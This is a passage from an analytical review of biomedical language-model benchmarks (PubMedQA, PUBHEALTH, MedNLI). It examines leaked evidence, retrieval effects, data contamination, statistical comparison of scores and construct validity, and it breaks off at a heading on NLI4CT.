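Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) argue in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* that this weakness affects the whole field. They say a realistic test of fact-checking needs evidence that is sufficient to justify the verdict and contains no information that existed only after the claim was checked. They call evidence that fails the second condition "leaked". None of the ten real-world misinformation datasets in their survey met both conditions.

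One example is the false claim that half a million sharks could be killed to make COVID-19 vaccines. Before the fact-check appeared, nobody had any reason to publish an article saying that vaccine production would not kill sharks, so a system that searches for text contradicting the claim would have found nothing. The fact-checkers had to find out where the claim came from, and they refuted it by showing that it wrongly assumed the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

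To see how common this is, Glockner and colleagues examined 100 misinformation claims from PolitiFact and Snopes. They set aside 25 that involved problems like doctored images or scam websites. Fact-checkers had refuted only 20 of the other 75 with evidence that directly contradicted the claim. For 49, the fact-checkers had relied on knowing the claim's source, such as a satirical article or a misread law.

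Glockner and colleagues also showed that models exploit leaked evidence. They used MultiFC, a large dataset that pairs fact-checked claims with search results, and found leaked evidence for about 70% of its misinformation claims. They then trained BERT to predict PolitiFact's verdicts from the search results alone. It was right 59% of the time when the results contained leaked evidence and 23% of the time when they didn't. Part of the gap could come from the two groups' different mixes of labels, but a test on the same claims with and without the leaks confirmed the effect.

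PUBHEALTH contains both the fact-checking articles and the text of the sources that journalists cited, which Kotonya and Toni collected where it was freely available. In their survey, Glockner and colleagues judged the dataset by the cited sources and rated its evidence as unleaked but insufficient, which is why their rating seems to contradict the Medicare example. They rated datasets that use the fact-checking article itself as sufficient but leaked, and this description fits the way Kotonya and Toni's own models used PUBHEALTH.

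Switching to the cited sources would remove most of the leaks but would also give the model some inconclusive or misleading evidence. In a similar dataset built from Snopes, annotators found that 45.5% of the passages selected by fact-checkers neither supported nor refuted the claim. Most of the rest supported it, although most of the claims were false. An article about a rumour naturally quotes it, and a model given the quotation without the journalist's reasoning may take it as confirmation.

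There are two fair replies to the argument. The first, which Glockner and colleagues make themselves, is that old fact-checks are valuable for recognising recurring rumours. A system that matches a new post to an existing verdict is useful even if it can't investigate anything new. The second is that evidence often exists before a medical claim is made. Researchers had tested vitamin C against colds long before many of the websites now promoting it existed. The argument is therefore strongest for the invented studies and conspiracy theories in PUBHEALTH, and weaker for claims about whether a treatment works.

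### CARE-XAI

*When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (Deka and Singh, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of evidence conditions. It uses CARE-XAI, a collection of 17,803 items from PubMedQA, SciFact, HealthVer, PUBHEALTH and HealthFC, each labelled "supported", "contradicted" or "unaddressed". The test set has 1,752 items, including 974 from PUBHEALTH and 105 from PubMedQA.

They tested two kinds of system that output only a label. Three were small biomedical classifiers (BioBERT, BioLinkBERT and PubMedBERT), each trained three times on CARE-XAI, and the others were general language models without that training. Each system labelled the claims without evidence, then with text retrieved from PubMed, and then with the reference evidence. The scores are macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1.

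| | Claim only | Retrieved PubMed text | Reference evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | 0.547 | 0.386 | 0.692 |
| Label-only language models | 0.331 | 0.343 | 0.648 |

Reference evidence nearly doubled the language models' score, while retrieved text barely changed it and made the classifiers much worse. Deka and Singh conclude that retrieval is the weakest step. This is probably right for scientific claims, but the reference evidence has an unfair advantage on PUBHEALTH. The reference texts average roughly 500 words, far too long for most of them to be PUBHEALTH's short explanations, so they very probably include its full articles, which contain the verdicts. A PubMed search could not find equivalent evidence for a new rumour. The gap between the last two columns therefore exaggerates how much better retrieval could help.

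#### What the classifiers learned from the claims alone

PUBHEALTH and PubMedQA lack partial-input baselines, and the classifiers' claim-only results are the closest available substitute. BioBERT's best run scored 0.513 on PUBHEALTH without evidence. If CARE-XAI counts "mixture" and "unproven" as "unaddressed", a program that answered "supported" for news agency headlines and "contradicted" for everything else would score about 0.48. BioBERT may therefore have learned little more than how to recognise these headlines.

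On PubMedQA, the same model scored 0.353, compared with about 0.24 for always answering "supported". This suggests the questions contain clues to the answers, or that BioBERT retained something useful from its earlier training on PubMed. The test set has 105 items, which is too few to show how much either contributes.

#### Why retrieval helped on one dataset and hurt on another

The language models' results changed little overall, but the change varied widely between datasets. The last column below gives Deka and Singh's measure of retrieval benefit, calculated from the classifiers.

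| Dataset | Language models, claim only | Language models, retrieved text | Retrieval benefit, classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 0.118 | 0.502 | 0.676 |
| SciFact | 0.291 | 0.486 | 0.435 |
| HealthVer | 0.453 | 0.408 | −0.030 |
| HealthFC | 0.335 | 0.471 | −0.222 |
| PUBHEALTH | 0.257 | 0.224 | −0.378 |

The gain on PubMedQA was large because each claim is a reworded paper title, and searching for it tends to find the paper. The source article was the top result for about 94 of the 105 claims. PubMed also shows the whole abstract, including the conclusion that the standard test leaves out, and Deka and Singh don't describe removing it. Their retrieval test was therefore probably close to the easy, reasoning-free version of PubMedQA in about nine cases out of ten.

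The starting score of 0.118 is also unusually low, about half what a program would get by always answering "supported". The language models must have labelled most claims "unaddressed" when they had nothing to read, so part of the gain came from their using that label less often once they had evidence.

On PUBHEALTH, 21 claims had a known PubMed article as their source, and the search found that article for one of them. Most of the dataset's claims have no such source because their evidence is in news reports and fact-checks. One example is a rumour that blamed a "Deep State" plot for the crash of a train carrying members of Congress. A language model called it "contradicted" from the claim alone, then changed its answer to "unaddressed" after reading the PubMed results. Medical abstracts don't address the cause of a train crash, so the second answer was correct about the text and wrong only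 by the fact-checkers' label. Deka and Singh nevertheless count the change as a distraction. Some of the harm attributed to retrieval on PUBHEALTH may come from similar cases.

#### How the benefit measure works

Deka and Singh call their measure Bio-GRACE. It uses the probability that a classifier gives to the correct label in three situations: with the claim alone (*p*_C), with retrieved text (*p*_R) and with reference evidence (*p*_G). For each item where the reference evidence helps, so that *p*_G is greater than *p*_C, the score is

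benefit = (*p*_R − *p*_C) / (*p*_G − *p*_C)

They limit each result to the range from −1 to 1 and take the average. (A tiny constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero.)

Suppose a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.4 from the claim alone and 0.9 with the reference evidence. Retrieved text that raises the probability to 0.65 recovers half the possible benefit and scores 0.5, while text that lowers it to 0.2 scores −0.4. The average score of 0.676 on PubMedQA means that retrieval recovered about two-thirds of the possible benefit. The negative average on PUBHEALTH means that retrieval tended to lower the probability of the correct label.

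This measure is more informative than checking whether a search found a particular article, because a different article may be just as useful. But it can exaggerate trivial changes. If the reference evidence raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.51 and the retrieved text lowers it to 0.49, the item scores −1, the worst possible result. The measure also ignores the third of cases in which the reference evidence didn't help.

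A simpler count of changed answers supports the main finding. On PubMedQA, retrieval corrected 29.4% of the classifiers' answers and turned 6.1% from right to wrong. On PUBHEALTH, it corrected 11.3% and turned 31.0% from right to wrong.

The benefit score applies to the classifiers, and retrieved text that distracts a small classifier may help a larger model. On HealthFC, the score is clearly negative, yet the language models improved from 0.335 to 0.471 with the same kind of retrieved text. Deka and Singh list HealthFC among the datasets where retrieval hurts, but this is true only of the classifiers.

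They also tried using retrieval only for the datasets where the benefit score was positive. This raised the classifiers from 0.547 to 0.567 and the language models from 0.343 to 0.381. The gains are modest, and the rule was chosen using the test results. A real system also wouldn't know which dataset a user's claim belonged to.

#### Shared evidence and disagreeing raters

About a third of the test items in CARE-XAI (588 of 1,752) have evidence text identical to text in another part of the dataset, so a model could have been trained on a test item's evidence. Deka and Singh removed 591 overlapping items and recalculated the scores. The score fell from 0.547 to 0.529 for the claim-only classifiers, and from 0.447 to 0.441 for language models trained on CARE-XAI to write out their evidence.

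The scores of untrained language models fell further, from 0.394 to 0.356, although these models had never seen the training items. The removed items must have been easier for them, so the overlap probably did little to inflate these scores. However, the check doesn't cover the classifiers that read the reference evidence, which could have benefited most from having seen the same text before.

Most of the systems in the study also had to write out evidence for their verdicts. Two master's students in biotechnology, who could see the trusted reference evidence, judged 100 of these outputs. Their agreement was poor, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.265 on whether the verdict was correct, 0.391 on whether the evidence supported it, 0.250 on whether the output raised a safety concern and 0.155 on whether it was useful.

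The students agreed about whether the verdict was correct on 69 of the 100 outputs, and judged it correct in only 13 of those. Deka and Singh had deliberately included many suspected errors, so these figures don't show how often the systems are right. The low agreement is more worrying, because two trained readers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence showed even when they had the right evidence. Better retrieval alone therefore won't settle many of the disputes over labels.

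### Have models already seen the answers?

PubMed abstracts are public, including the conclusions that PubMedQA leaves out, and so are fact-checkers' verdicts. Modern language models were probably trained on many of both. PubMedQA and PUBHEALTH are also freely available with their labels, but MedNLI is not.

Whether recall counts as cheating depends on the test. In a closed-book test of medical knowledge, a model can legitimately answer by remembering what a study found, but not by remembering the benchmark's label. In the standard PubMedQA test, both are a problem because the model is supposed to work out the answer from the results. A model that recalls the conclusion is taking something closer to the easier, reasoning-free test.

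Existing scores give some indirect evidence against widespread memorisation of PubMedQA's labels. The closed-book questions use the papers' own titles, which should strongly prompt any memorised answers, yet all five of Huang and colleagues' models scored below 55.2%. With the abstract supplied, none of Nananukul and Kejriwal's fourteen models scored above 81.6%, whereas a model that had memorised the labels should score close to 100%. A model could still have memorised some items, and the abstract might trigger recall of a conclusion that the title alone does not.

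Nananukul and Kejriwal tried a more direct test on three other medical benchmarks. They showed each model only the answer options of a multiple-choice question, asked it to reconstruct the question, and used another model to judge whether the result matched the original. The strongest models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions, and the weakest 9.3%. On average, models were 7.4 points more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct.

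This is suggestive, but a knowledgeable model may be able to guess what a question was about from four drug names, and questions that are easy to guess may also be easy to answer. Nananukul and Kejriwal rightly treat the test as an indirect measure of memory. They also found that the models could not reconstruct most of the questions they answered correctly, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the scores.

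PubMedQA was left out because its options are always "yes", "no" and "maybe", which give no hint of the question. The same problem rules out PUBHEALTH and MedNLI, which also use the same set of labels for every item.

A test for PubMedQA could instead ask for details that are almost impossible to guess. If a model given only the title of the statin study could give the number of patients (203) and the number on statins (77), it would almost certainly have been trained on the abstract. Researchers could then compare its accuracy on papers whose details it can reproduce with its accuracy on other papers. They could also change the results in the abstract, so that atrial fibrillation became more common in the statin group, and check whether the model's answer changed. A model that still answered "yes" would be relying on memory or habit.

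For PUBHEALTH, the simplest check would be to collect claims that fact-checkers examined after the model's training ended. The original claims all date from May 2020 or earlier, so their verdicts have been online for years and could be in any current model's training data. New claims would solve that problem only if the model could not search the web, or if the search excluded everything published after the fact-check. Blocking the fact-checkers' websites would not be enough, because other sites repeat their verdicts, as Glockner and colleagues found with MultiFC.

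## How have models scored, and what can a difference in scores show?

The best published accuracy on PubMedQA for models given the abstracts rose only from 81.8% in May 2023 to 82.2% in April 2026, a gain of two questions out of 500. On MedNLI, the best recent models get about 91% right from a plain prompt, close to the 90.0% that a model trained on clinical notes reached in 2023. The best four-label result on PUBHEALTH appears to be a macro-F1 of 72.0% from 2024, compared with 70.5% in the original paper.

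### PubMedQA since 2019

The official PubMedQA leaderboard covers the standard test, in which a model reads the abstract without its conclusion. It lists 24 models, the newest from April 2024. *Benchmarking GPT-5 for biomedical natural language processing* (Hou, Zhan and Zhang, 2025) reports results for GPT-5, and Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for Gemini 3. Google's scores probably come from the standard test, because they are all multiples of 0.2 points, as they would be on 500 questions, and are far too high for models that weren't given the abstracts.

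| Date | Model | Accuracy, 500 test questions | Training or prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | BioBERT | 68.1% | Fine-tuned on all three subsets |
| March 2022 | BioLinkBERT (large) | 72.2% | Fine-tuned |
| December 2022 | Codex | 78.2% | Five worked examples |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 75.2% | No examples |
| May 2023 | Med-PaLM 2 | 81.8% | Best of several prompting methods |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 | 82.0% | Medprompt |
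| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 73.4% | No examples |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 72.4% | Five worked examples |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | 80.8% | Google's own prompt |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 82.2% | Google's own prompt |

The prompt can affect a score more than the choice of model does. GPT-4 answered 34 more questions correctly with Medprompt, a Microsoft method that picks relevant worked examples and combines several answers. This moved it from sixteenth place on the leaderboard to first.

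GPT-5 did slightly worse with five worked examples, though. Hou and colleagues drew the examples from a training set of 190,142 questions. That set and their 21,127 validation questions add up to 211,269, exactly the size of PubMedQA's artificial subset. No question in that subset has the answer "maybe", so the examples couldn't have shown GPT-5 when to give that answer.

In Hou and colleagues' evaluation, GPT-5 scored 73.4% on PubMedQA. That is lower than the 78.0% scored by one M.D. candidate and equal to the score of DRAGON, a 2022 model with only 360 million parameters. This result is poor support for their conclusion that models like GPT-5 perform well enough to be deployed for biomedical question answering.

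Models that are far apart on other tests can also score close together on PubMedQA. In Google's report, Gemini 3 Pro scores 82.2% on PubMedQA, 5 points above MedGemma 27B, a much smaller medical model (77.2%). On the text questions of MedXpertQA, a harder medical exam, the gap is 56 points (78.2% to 21.8%). The smallest MedGemma's PubMedQA score fell from 73.4% to 67.6% between versions, while its MedXpertQA score rose slightly. Google had changed its prompts in the meantime, which may explain some of the fall.

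Some much higher scores come from PubMedQA's artificial subset. *DocTalk*, which almost certainly used that subset, reports that training on 500 questions about hospital discharge summaries raised Llama-3.1-8B from 93.1% to 97.7%. In 2019, Jin and colleagues got 96.5% on artificial questions with BioBERT. After further training on the expert-labelled questions, the same model scored 66.9% on the real test. A PubMedQA score in the high nineties is therefore a reason to check which questions the model answered.

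### How large does a gap have to be?

The 500 test questions are a sample, and another 500 of the same kind would give the same model a somewhat different score. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

An accuracy of 80% on 500 questions has a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, so the model's true accuracy on questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 76.5% to 83.5%. If two models each answered a separate sample of 500 questions, the margin of error on the difference between their scores would be larger, about 5 points, because both scores would vary.

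GPT-4 with Medprompt is first on the leaderboard with 410 correct answers, and Med-PaLM 2 is second with 409. A one-question lead is no evidence that either model is better. The top nine scores are between 79.0% and 82.0%, so their order could easily change with a new set of questions.

These models answered the same questions, however, which makes a more sensitive comparison possible. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't help to separate them. McNemar's test uses only the rest. If *b* is the number of questions that only model A got right, and *c* the number that only model B got right, then

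*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

A value above 2 or below −2 is unlikely to be due to chance. Suppose model A scores 83% and model B 80%, a difference of 15 questions. The result depends on how often they disagree:

| Only A right | Only B right | *z* | Could the gap be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 3.0 | Very unlikely |
| 83 | 68 | 1.2 | Easily |

In the case with 83 and 68, the models' mistakes are unrelated, and the paired test is no better than comparing two separate samples. Models usually get many of the same questions wrong, which moves the result towards the other case. But pairing can't make a lead of one question meaningful. Even if Medprompt and Med-PaLM 2 agreed on the other 499 questions, two equally good models would each have the same chance of being ahead on the remaining one.

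A paired test needs each model's answer to each question, but the leaderboard gives only totals. AIMS has released these answers for 13 models on Stanford's version of PubMedQA. Its page describes 1,000 questions but gives a total of 1,500 items, so a test on this data would first require finding out what the other 500 are.

These calculations account only for chance in which questions the test includes. They don't account for the choice of prompt, and a researcher who tries several prompts and reports the best result will tend to overstate how good the model is.

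### What does it mean to beat the human score?

In December 2022, Codex became the first model on the leaderboard to pass the human score of 78.0%, by one question. Zhang et al. (2026), in *PubMed Reasoner*, built a system that searches PubMed and refines its queries as it goes. With GPT-4o it scored 78.32%, which they describe as "slightly surpassing human experts". That lead is less than two questions, and the human score came from one M.D. candidate who hadn't seen the papers' conclusions.

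Jin and colleagues call the 78.0% a lower bound on human performance, so a model that scores higher, even by a wide margin, hasn't been shown to outperform doctors.

It isn't clear that any model is better than even this one annotator. If we treat the two scores as separate samples, a model would need about 83% to be clearly ahead of the annotator's 78%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored just below that. Jin and colleagues recorded the annotator's answer to every question, so a paired test could give a firmer result, but it would still favour the annotator, who helped to settle the labels.

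### When accuracy and macro-F1 disagree

The leaderboard gives a macro-F1 for the annotator and for only two of its 24 models. One of the two is a Microsoft system from January 2023 that combined GPT-3.5 with a smaller model, Z-Code++.

| | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 + Z-Code++ | 79.6% | 55.8% |
| Human annotator | 78.0% | 72.2% |
| BioBERT | 68.1% | 52.7% |

The Microsoft system scores slightly higher than the annotator on accuracy but more than 16 points lower on macro-F1, where it scores only about 3 points higher than BioBERT.

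The gap between the published accuracy (79.6%) and macro-F1 (55.8%) most likely comes from the "maybe" questions, because a model that never answers "maybe" can still reach 89% accuracy. Such a model would get exactly the published scores if it recognised 250 of the 276 "yes" questions and 148 of the 169 "no" questions, and answered "yes" to 33 of the "maybe" questions and "no" to the other 22. Other combinations of answers would also fit, but all of them require a very low F1 for "maybe".

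The best current models could also be getting every "maybe" question wrong. Gemini 3 Pro's 89 wrong answers could include all of them, in which case it answered 92% of the other questions correctly. Accuracy alone doesn't rule this out, so laboratories should also publish the F1 for each label.

### MedNLI

The best score on MedNLI in 2018 was about 77%. The 98.0% score from the 2019 competition depended on exploiting how the pairs were grouped and ordered, so the 90.0% score from 2023 better shows how much fine-tuned models have improved.

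The most useful recent results come from *HealMed* (August 2026), which tested 14 models on 150 MedNLI pairs in English and in eight translations. The prompt described the model as a medical expert, asked for a one-letter answer and included no worked examples. The table gives the accuracy of eight of the models.

| Model | English | Zulu |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.3% | 76.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.3% | 81.3% |
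| o4-mini | 90.7% | 79.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.3% | 84.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.7% | 57.3% |
| MediPhi (3.8 billion parameters, medical) | 86.0% | 38.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, without extended reasoning | 75.3% | 30.7% |

With only 150 pairs, a score of 90% has a margin of error of nearly 5 points either way. Gemini 3 Flash got nine more pairs right than GPT-5.4, which could be chance unless a paired test shows otherwise. MedGemma 27B also got nine more pairs right in Portuguese (88.0%) than in English (82.0%), and it is hard to believe that it understands Portuguese notes better, so a gap of this size can arise easily. Most models also ran at a setting that makes their answers partly random, and each answered only once.

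MediPhi and GPT-5.4 are only one pair apart in English but differ much more in Zulu, where MediPhi is close to guessing and GPT-5.4 scores only 6 points lower than in English. Translation quality can't explain this difference, because both models were given the same Zulu text. It does matter for smaller differences. When medical experts corrected the machine translations, average MedNLI accuracy shifted by 3.4 points in Chinese and 3.3 in Swahili, relative to English.

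An accuracy of 91% is higher than the roughly 85% agreement between two radiologists in MedNLI's pilot, which suggests that scores can't rise much further in a way that anyone could interpret. Once a model agrees with the doctor who wrote a pair more often than a colleague would, further gains may only mean that it is better at guessing what that doctor had in mind. The comparison doesn't show that models are better than radiologists, because the pilot used different pairs and the doctors who wrote the final dataset may have made their hypotheses clearer.

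Smaller models can still gain from training on related tasks. Jullien, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models*, fine-tuned models of up to four billion parameters on inferences about clinical trials. After this training, 75% of the models did better on MedNLI and a task on matching patients to trials. On the original clinical-trial task, the type of prompt alone explained up to 44% of the variation in macro-F1.

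### PUBHEALTH

*Tell Me Why* (Zarharan, Wullschleger and colleagues, 2024) compared prompting with fine-tuning on 1,232 PUBHEALTH test claims. Each model read the claim and GPT-3.5's summary of the accompanying article. The table includes weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for each label, weighted by how common the label is.

| Model | Setting | Macro-F1 | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | No examples | 53.2% | 69.8% |
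| GPT-4 | Two examples | 53.0% | 69.7% |
| Falcon-180B | Two examples | 57.9% | 74.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | Fine-tuned | 68.5% | 80.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Fine-tuned | 72.0% | 82.5% |

After fine-tuning, the small model Mistral-7B beat GPT-4 by almost 19 points on macro-F1 on PUBHEALTH. Greater medical knowledge is unlikely to explain the gap. GPT-4's prompt defined "true" as meaning that the text supported the claim, and "unproven" as meaning that there was not enough information. Many of PUBHEALTH's labels don't follow those definitions, especially those based on HealthNewsReview's star ratings. Fine-tuning on 9,798 claims lets a model learn how the labels were assigned, including which kinds of headline are always "true".

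Zarharan and colleagues note that 72.0% is slightly higher than the 70.5% that Kotonya and Toni reported for SciBERT. The two results come from different versions of the test set, and SciBERT's input was five selected sentences instead of a summary. The test set has only 45 "unproven" claims, so about four more correct answers on them could produce the whole 1.5-point gain.

Some models also rank differently on macro-F1 and weighted F1. When Zarharan and colleagues gave models a few examples and asked for a verdict and an explanation together, an older version of GPT-3.5 scored higher than Vicuna-13B on macro-F1 (56.6% vs. 54.8%) but lower on weighted F1 (72.9% vs. 75.0%).

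The most extreme case in the same results, Mistral-7B's macro-F1 of 51.6% and weighted F1 of 81.8%, can't be right. A macro-F1 of 51.6% means that the four labels' F1 scores add up to about 2.06. Even if "true" and "false", the two most common labels, had perfect scores, the weighted F1 could only reach about 81.1%. Either one of the figures is a misprint or they don't cover the full test set.

Newer models seem to have no published results on PUBHEALTH's four labels. The 2026 tests on CARE-XAI use three labels, so their scores aren't comparable with the four-label scores.

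### Do newer models handle uncertainty better?

Separate scores for "maybe" and "unproven" are rare, but other medical benchmarks have similar labels. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) has 750 questions about patients' electronic records. Each answer is "yes", "no", "indeterminate" because evidence is missing, or "indeterminate" because the evidence is ambiguous. The table shows the F1 score for each label.

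| Model | Yes | No | Evidence missing | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.809 | 0.771 | 0.628 | 0.596 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.830 | 0.762 | 0.605 | 0.600 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.795 | 0.740 | 0.619 | 0.500 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.771 | 0.733 | 0.653 | 0.500 |

Every model did worse on the indeterminate labels than on "yes" and "no", partly because few questions have indeterminate labels. The published recall figures imply that only 27 questions are "ambiguous", 123 lack evidence and 600 have definite answers. If a model wrongly labels 5% of those 600 "ambiguous", it will make 30 such errors, which is more than the number of questions that are correctly labelled "ambiguous". With only 27 of these questions, the differences between models on "ambiguous" could also easily be due to chance.

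Recall doesn't have this problem, because it is calculated only from questions whose correct answer is the label being measured. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) found low recall on "uncertain effect" for every model it tested. Prompting the models to assess the quality of the studies helped the five weakest, but DeepSeek V3, the best model with the basic prompt, got nearly 20% worse. So PubMedQA's odd definition of "maybe" is probably not the only reason models struggle with middle labels.

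### What laboratories report now

Developers used to report PubMedQA scores routinely when they introduced a medical or general model. Sayed and Schuldt (2025), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, list it among the tests used for GPT-4, Medprompt, Med-PaLM 2, Claude 3 and Meditron. Of the five medical tests they compare, only PubMedQA appears on all four leaderboards in their survey. One of these leaderboards, MIRAGE, evaluates systems that search for evidence, so its PubMedQA scores aren't comparable with the official ones.

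The strongest models of late 2026, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, seem to have no published scores on PubMedQA, PUBHEALTH or MedNLI. Google still reported PubMedQA scores in April 2026, but attention has moved to tests such as OpenAI's HealthBench, which Sayed and Schuldt describe as a set of realistic health conversations, each graded against criteria that physicians wrote. A 2026 successor, HealthBench Professional, uses real conversations with clinicians.

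These newer tests are closer to how people use chatbots, and they require more than choosing one of three answers. But they test many abilities at once, including communication and safe advice, so a good score on HealthBench is only indirect evidence that a model can tell whether an abstract supports a claim.

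## Do high scores show reliable medical reasoning?

PubMedQA, PUBHEALTH and MedNLI test little of the reasoning a doctor needs beyond working out what one abstract shows. A doctor deciding whether to give a patient statins before heart surgery, for example, also has to judge how well the study was designed, compare it with trials such as STICS, and ask whether its patients resembled hers. She has to admit when the evidence is too weak to settle the matter, and her answer shouldn't depend on how the question is phrased.

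| What reliable reasoning requires | PubMedQA | PUBHEALTH | MedNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the quality of a study | No: the label depends on the results, however weak the design | Hardly: the fact-checkers may have judged it, but the model only reads their article | No |
| Weighing several studies | No: each question comes with one abstract | Hardly: any weighing happened before the article appeared | No |
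| Applying results to a patient | No | No | Partly: the items concern patients, but the model decides nothing about their care |
| Admitting uncertainty | A little: 11% of labels are "maybe", mostly for mixed results | A little: 3% of claims are "unproven" | In a narrow sense: a third of the pairs are "neutral" |
| Giving the same answer when the wording changes | No | No | No |

Real cases also develop over time. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) defines clinical reasoning as a process in which someone "integrates and updates information across time and evidence sources" to understand a patient's problem and plan what to do. Every item in the three datasets stands alone, so a model never has to revise a conclusion when a new test result arrives.

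Models with high scores may still reason well. A model that scores 82% on PubMedQA may also be very good at judging study design, but we would need a different test to find out.

### Do benchmark scores predict performance on real cases?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is taken to measure. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for traits such as intelligence and depression, which nobody can measure directly. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, argue that medical benchmarks need the same scrutiny, and describe several kinds of evidence that could support a test:

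- **Criterion validity:** scores predict some outcome outside the test. For PubMedQA, this might be how accurately a model summarises new studies for doctors.
- **Content validity:** the items represent the whole field. PubMedQA is weak here, because it draws on only about half a percent of PubMed.
- **Construct validity in the narrower sense:** differences in scores come from differences in the ability itself. GPT-4 gained 34 PubMedQA questions from a better prompt, so some of the variation in scores must have another source.

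Alaa and colleagues then tested MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from the American medical licensing exam, against the records of a large academic hospital. The experiment did not include PubMedQA, PUBHEALTH or MedNLI, so it is only indirect evidence about them.

The correct answer to a MedQA question is usually a drug or a diagnosis. For each question, the researchers searched the hospital's records for ten doctors' notes that mentioned that drug or diagnosis in the section on assessment and treatment. They then compared each model's accuracy on the exam questions with its accuracy on the matching cases. The last column below is not in the paper. It is calculated from the other three, assuming that every question had the same number of cases.

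| Model | MedQA | Real cases | Real cases, after a correct MedQA answer | Real cases, after a wrong MedQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

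For four of the seven models studied by Alaa and colleagues, success on real cases was at least two and a half times as likely after a correct answer to a similar MedQA question as after a wrong one. Alaa and colleagues conclude that a correct answer doesn't strongly predict success on similar cases, because accuracy after a correct answer is only 1 to 14 points above overall accuracy. Their comparison understates the benchmark's value. Overall accuracy already includes the cases that match correctly answered questions, so it is fairer to compare those cases with the ones that match wrong answers.

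MedQA scores were a much worse guide to which model to choose. Llama 3 had the second-lowest MedQA score but did best on the real cases. Across the seven models, the two accuracies had almost no correlation (about −0.06). Seven models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but a hospital that picked the top scorer on MedQA would have had a model that got 36% of the real cases right instead of 48%.

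The matching was also rough. A drug may appear in a doctor's plan because the patient has taken it for years, so the case may have little in common with the exam question. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, which probably explains part of its low score. All seven models are also old.

Researchers could run similar experiments for the three datasets. For MedNLI, doctors could write statements about current patients, and researchers could check whether the models that score highest on MedNLI are also the best at judging those statements against the patients' full records. For PubMedQA, specialists could grade models' interpretations of newly published trials.

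Many benchmarks lack evidence that they measure what they claim to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the articles gave some evidence of this, called construct validity. Their standard was generous, since using real-world tasks could count as evidence. PubMedQA might well have met it, because its questions come from real papers, but PubMedQA and MedNLI appeared too early for the review. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

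### Does the answer survive a change of wording?

A model that understands an abstract should give the same answer however the question is worded. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, examined 56 medical benchmarks, including PubMedQA but not PUBHEALTH or MedNLI, and found that 50 had no way to test robustness to changes in the input. For this reason, Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include variations of the same item.

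Zhao and Yang (2026) altered the wording of PubMedQA's questions. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, they gave four small models, released between 2023 and 2025, 100 PubMedQA questions in three versions. The first was the original. The second put a false health claim before the question, along with a warning that no evidence supported the claim. The third replaced medical terms in the question with everyday ones and left the abstract unchanged.

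| Model | Original | False claim added | Everyday terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 73% | 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 54% | 44% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 52% | 43% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44% | 43% | 42% |

Everyday terms lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points, and false claims by almost 6. One question, labelled "yes", asked whether survival after lung cancer surgery differs between men and women. When Zhao and Yang added a weakly related claim about how hospitals prioritise patients for intensive care, three of the four models changed their answer from "yes" to "maybe".

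The sample is small, since one percentage point is one question. Three of the models also scored below PubMedQA's majority baseline of 55.2%, so they had little understanding for false claims to impair. Zhao and Yang, who also used two other datasets, write that the confidence intervals with and without false claims didn't overlap, but their table of overall results shows this only for Mistral 7B.

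An average can also hide large changes in individual scores when questions are reworded. *BioPulse-QA* (2026) tested four models from 2024 on paraphrased questions about drug labels, clinical trials and treatment guidelines. Of the 12 F1 scores, seven rose, four fell and one stayed the same. The average change was less than one point, but individual scores moved by as much as 15.

The models of 2021 were more sensitive to altered text. According to *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training* (2021), training models on items with deliberately altered characters raised their scores on such items by an average of 10.8 points for MedNLI and 10.6 for PubMedQA. The alterations had presumably lowered scores by at least that much before this training.

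#### NLI4CT

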